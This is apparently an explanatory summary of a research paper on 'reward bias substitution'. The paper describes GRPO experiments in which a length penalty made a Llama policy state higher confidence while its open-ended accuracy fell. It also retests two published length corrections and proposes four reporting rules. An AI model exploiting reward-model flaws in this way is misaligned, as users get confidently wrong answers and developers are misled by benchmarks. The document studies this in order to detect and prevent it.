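*Reward Bias Substitution* cites an earlier result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a reward model with low average error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning one far worse than a policy trained on the true reward. Rare answers can cause this. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a policy's answers has a true quality of −1 but gets a score of 10, and the rest have a true quality and score of 0. The average error is only about 0.001 points, but at β = 1, the best policy according to these scores writes the bad answers 69% of the time.

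Fluri and colleagues' result is about how well one statistic, the average error, predicts the outcome of training with a given reward model. The newer theorem is about a change to a reward model and covers every statistic that a test set can provide. The results also differ in what the developer doesn't know. In the example with rare answers, the average hides a large error. In the four cases above, the developer can know every score and every answer's true quality on the test set, but doesn't know which features occur together in the policy's answers.

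### What a length penalty did to a policy

The researchers then looked for the problem in real training. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps with Skywork's main V2 model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
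| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the 8-point penalty, the policy got many more open-ended questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would miss both problems and call the penalty a success. Training without a penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty is the likely cause. The researchers also tested sycophancy by questioning the policy's answers, and found no clear trend in how often it abandoned a right answer.

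The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Higher confidence accounts for only 4 of those 19 points, and lower accuracy accounts for the other 15. The researchers interpret the change as a bias moving from length to confidence. They think the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds length and which reward models tend to score lower anyway, but they didn't directly test whether confidence came to affect the score more.

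The 8-point penalty also overcorrected the bias, leaving answers 22 tokens shorter than their original length. Training without a penalty made answers only 12 tokens longer, although a 256-token limit during training left little room for growth. The 4-point penalty brought answers close to their original length, and the drop in accuracy to 0.52 was within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a heavy penalty can do harm that a common benchmark misses, but weaker evidence that a moderate one does.

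### Two published corrections, tested again

The researchers also tested two published corrections for length. Huang and colleagues subtract from each answer's score the average for answers of similar length, and Fein and colleagues remove a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models was used to choose the highest-scoring answer with and without correction. In the table, a win rate above 50% means a judge preferred the answers chosen with correction, after an adjustment for length. The correlations are between length and score among answers to the same prompt.

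| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, Huang | Win rate, Huang | Correlation, Fein | Win rate, Fein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| Ai2 RewardBench 2 model | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 8B) | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
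| Skywork V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

Huang and colleagues' method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation, which it targets, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the set best-of-N chooses from, three of the five models ended up with a stronger length preference than before, in favor of shorter answers. On grade-school math, the correction lowered the accuracy of the Ai2 model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

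Looking within prompts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Fein and colleagues' correction almost eliminated the Ai2 model's within-prompt correlation, but that model had the lowest win rate in the table.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Huang and colleagues. Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein worked on both *Reward Bias Substitution* and one of the two corrections it tests. *Reward Bias Substitution* also uses Huang and colleagues' correction at a single strength, although they leave users to adjust it for each reward model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with DPO on corrected scores had win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than policies trained on uncorrected scores. The changes in the new test are mostly small, and even a length-adjusted win rate can shift with length. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the three clear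 losses could be due to overcorrection or a bias moving elsewhere.

### What 30 papers reported

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 papers on correcting biases, none of which has the evidence needed to show that a correction succeeded without side effects. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new test. One of the other three, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), tested an existing method of balancing the training data by length. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. When GPT-4o compared them with answers from a policy trained without balancing, it preferred the balanced policy's answers in 25% of cases and the other policy's in 45%.

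Twelve papers report better policies or better selected answers but don't track enough other features. The remaining 13 either don't measure the effect on a policy's quality or don't separate that effect from those of other changes. This lack of proof doesn't mean the methods failed. The twelve papers with better results are useful to a developer whose goal is a higher benchmark score. They provide much less evidence about safe behavior, and none of the 30 papers measured how confident the policies sounded.

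### How much the theorem settles

The theorem shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. The four cases are artificial, with features that are completely uncorrelated on the test set and strongly correlated in the policy's answers. Real test sets may resemble a policy's answers more closely. The table of published corrections gives a rough idea of the frequency. Across the ten combinations of a correction and a reward model, the correction clearly improved the win rate in six, clearly lowered it in three and made no clear difference in one. They all share the same prompts and policy, so they are far from a representative sample.

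Even if a fixed test can't prove that a bias has been removed, it can help a developer discard bad corrections before running more expensive tests on the rest, just as benchmarks help rule out bad reward models.

Testing the policy can only detect changes in the features a developer measures. The researchers accept this and recommend claiming only that no bias moved to the measured features. Averages can also hide a change. If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence may stay the same. Measuring more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

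The features chosen should therefore be those likely to change along with the target. When the target is length, sycophancy is a plausible candidate. The researchers analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. The models also gave one-word verdicts in a separate query, but whether a verdict sided with the person had no reliable link to the length of the longer answer. The link between sycophancy and length may therefore depend on how sycophancy is measured.

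### Four reporting rules and their cost

The researchers ask anyone who claims to have corrected a bias to follow four rules:

1. Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, and report how the answers change in quality and in each measured feature.
2. Include features that the correction didn't target. The minimum set is length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, since a change in spread acts like a change in β.
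4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies of different lineages. Estimate the correction from differences between answers to the same prompt, so that arbitrary offsets between prompts don't affect it.

A developer could replace "we fixed the length bias" with something like this: "In best-of-64 sampling with two named policies, the correction shortened answers by 15% and changed accuracy, stated confidence and sycophancy by at most two points each. We measured no other features."

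The rough estimates below assume $3 per GPU-hour and one cent per judgment by a language model. The best-of-64 test uses 500 prompts each for general quality, factual questions and sycophancy. For each of two reference policies, the training tests include four runs with the correction and four without it.

| Test | Answers to generate | GPU-hours | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 with two 8-billion-parameter policies | 192,000 | 10 | 6,000 | $90 |
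| 16 short training runs, 3-billion-parameter policies | 38,000 | 30 | 24,000 | $330 |
| 16 longer training runs, 8-billion-parameter policies | 4.1 million | 500 | 24,000 | $1,740 |

The best-of-64 test is cheap enough for even a small developer because both versions of the reward model can score the same answers. Its main expense is probably staff time. The test can't reveal behaviors that a policy develops only during training.

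The short training runs use the settings of the length-penalty experiment, which work out to only 2,400 answers per run. Runs this short can give noisy results. With the 8-point penalty, the 95% range for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.29 to 0.52. Halving the width of that range would take about 16 runs of each combination instead of four, which would raise the cost of the longer training test to about $7,000.
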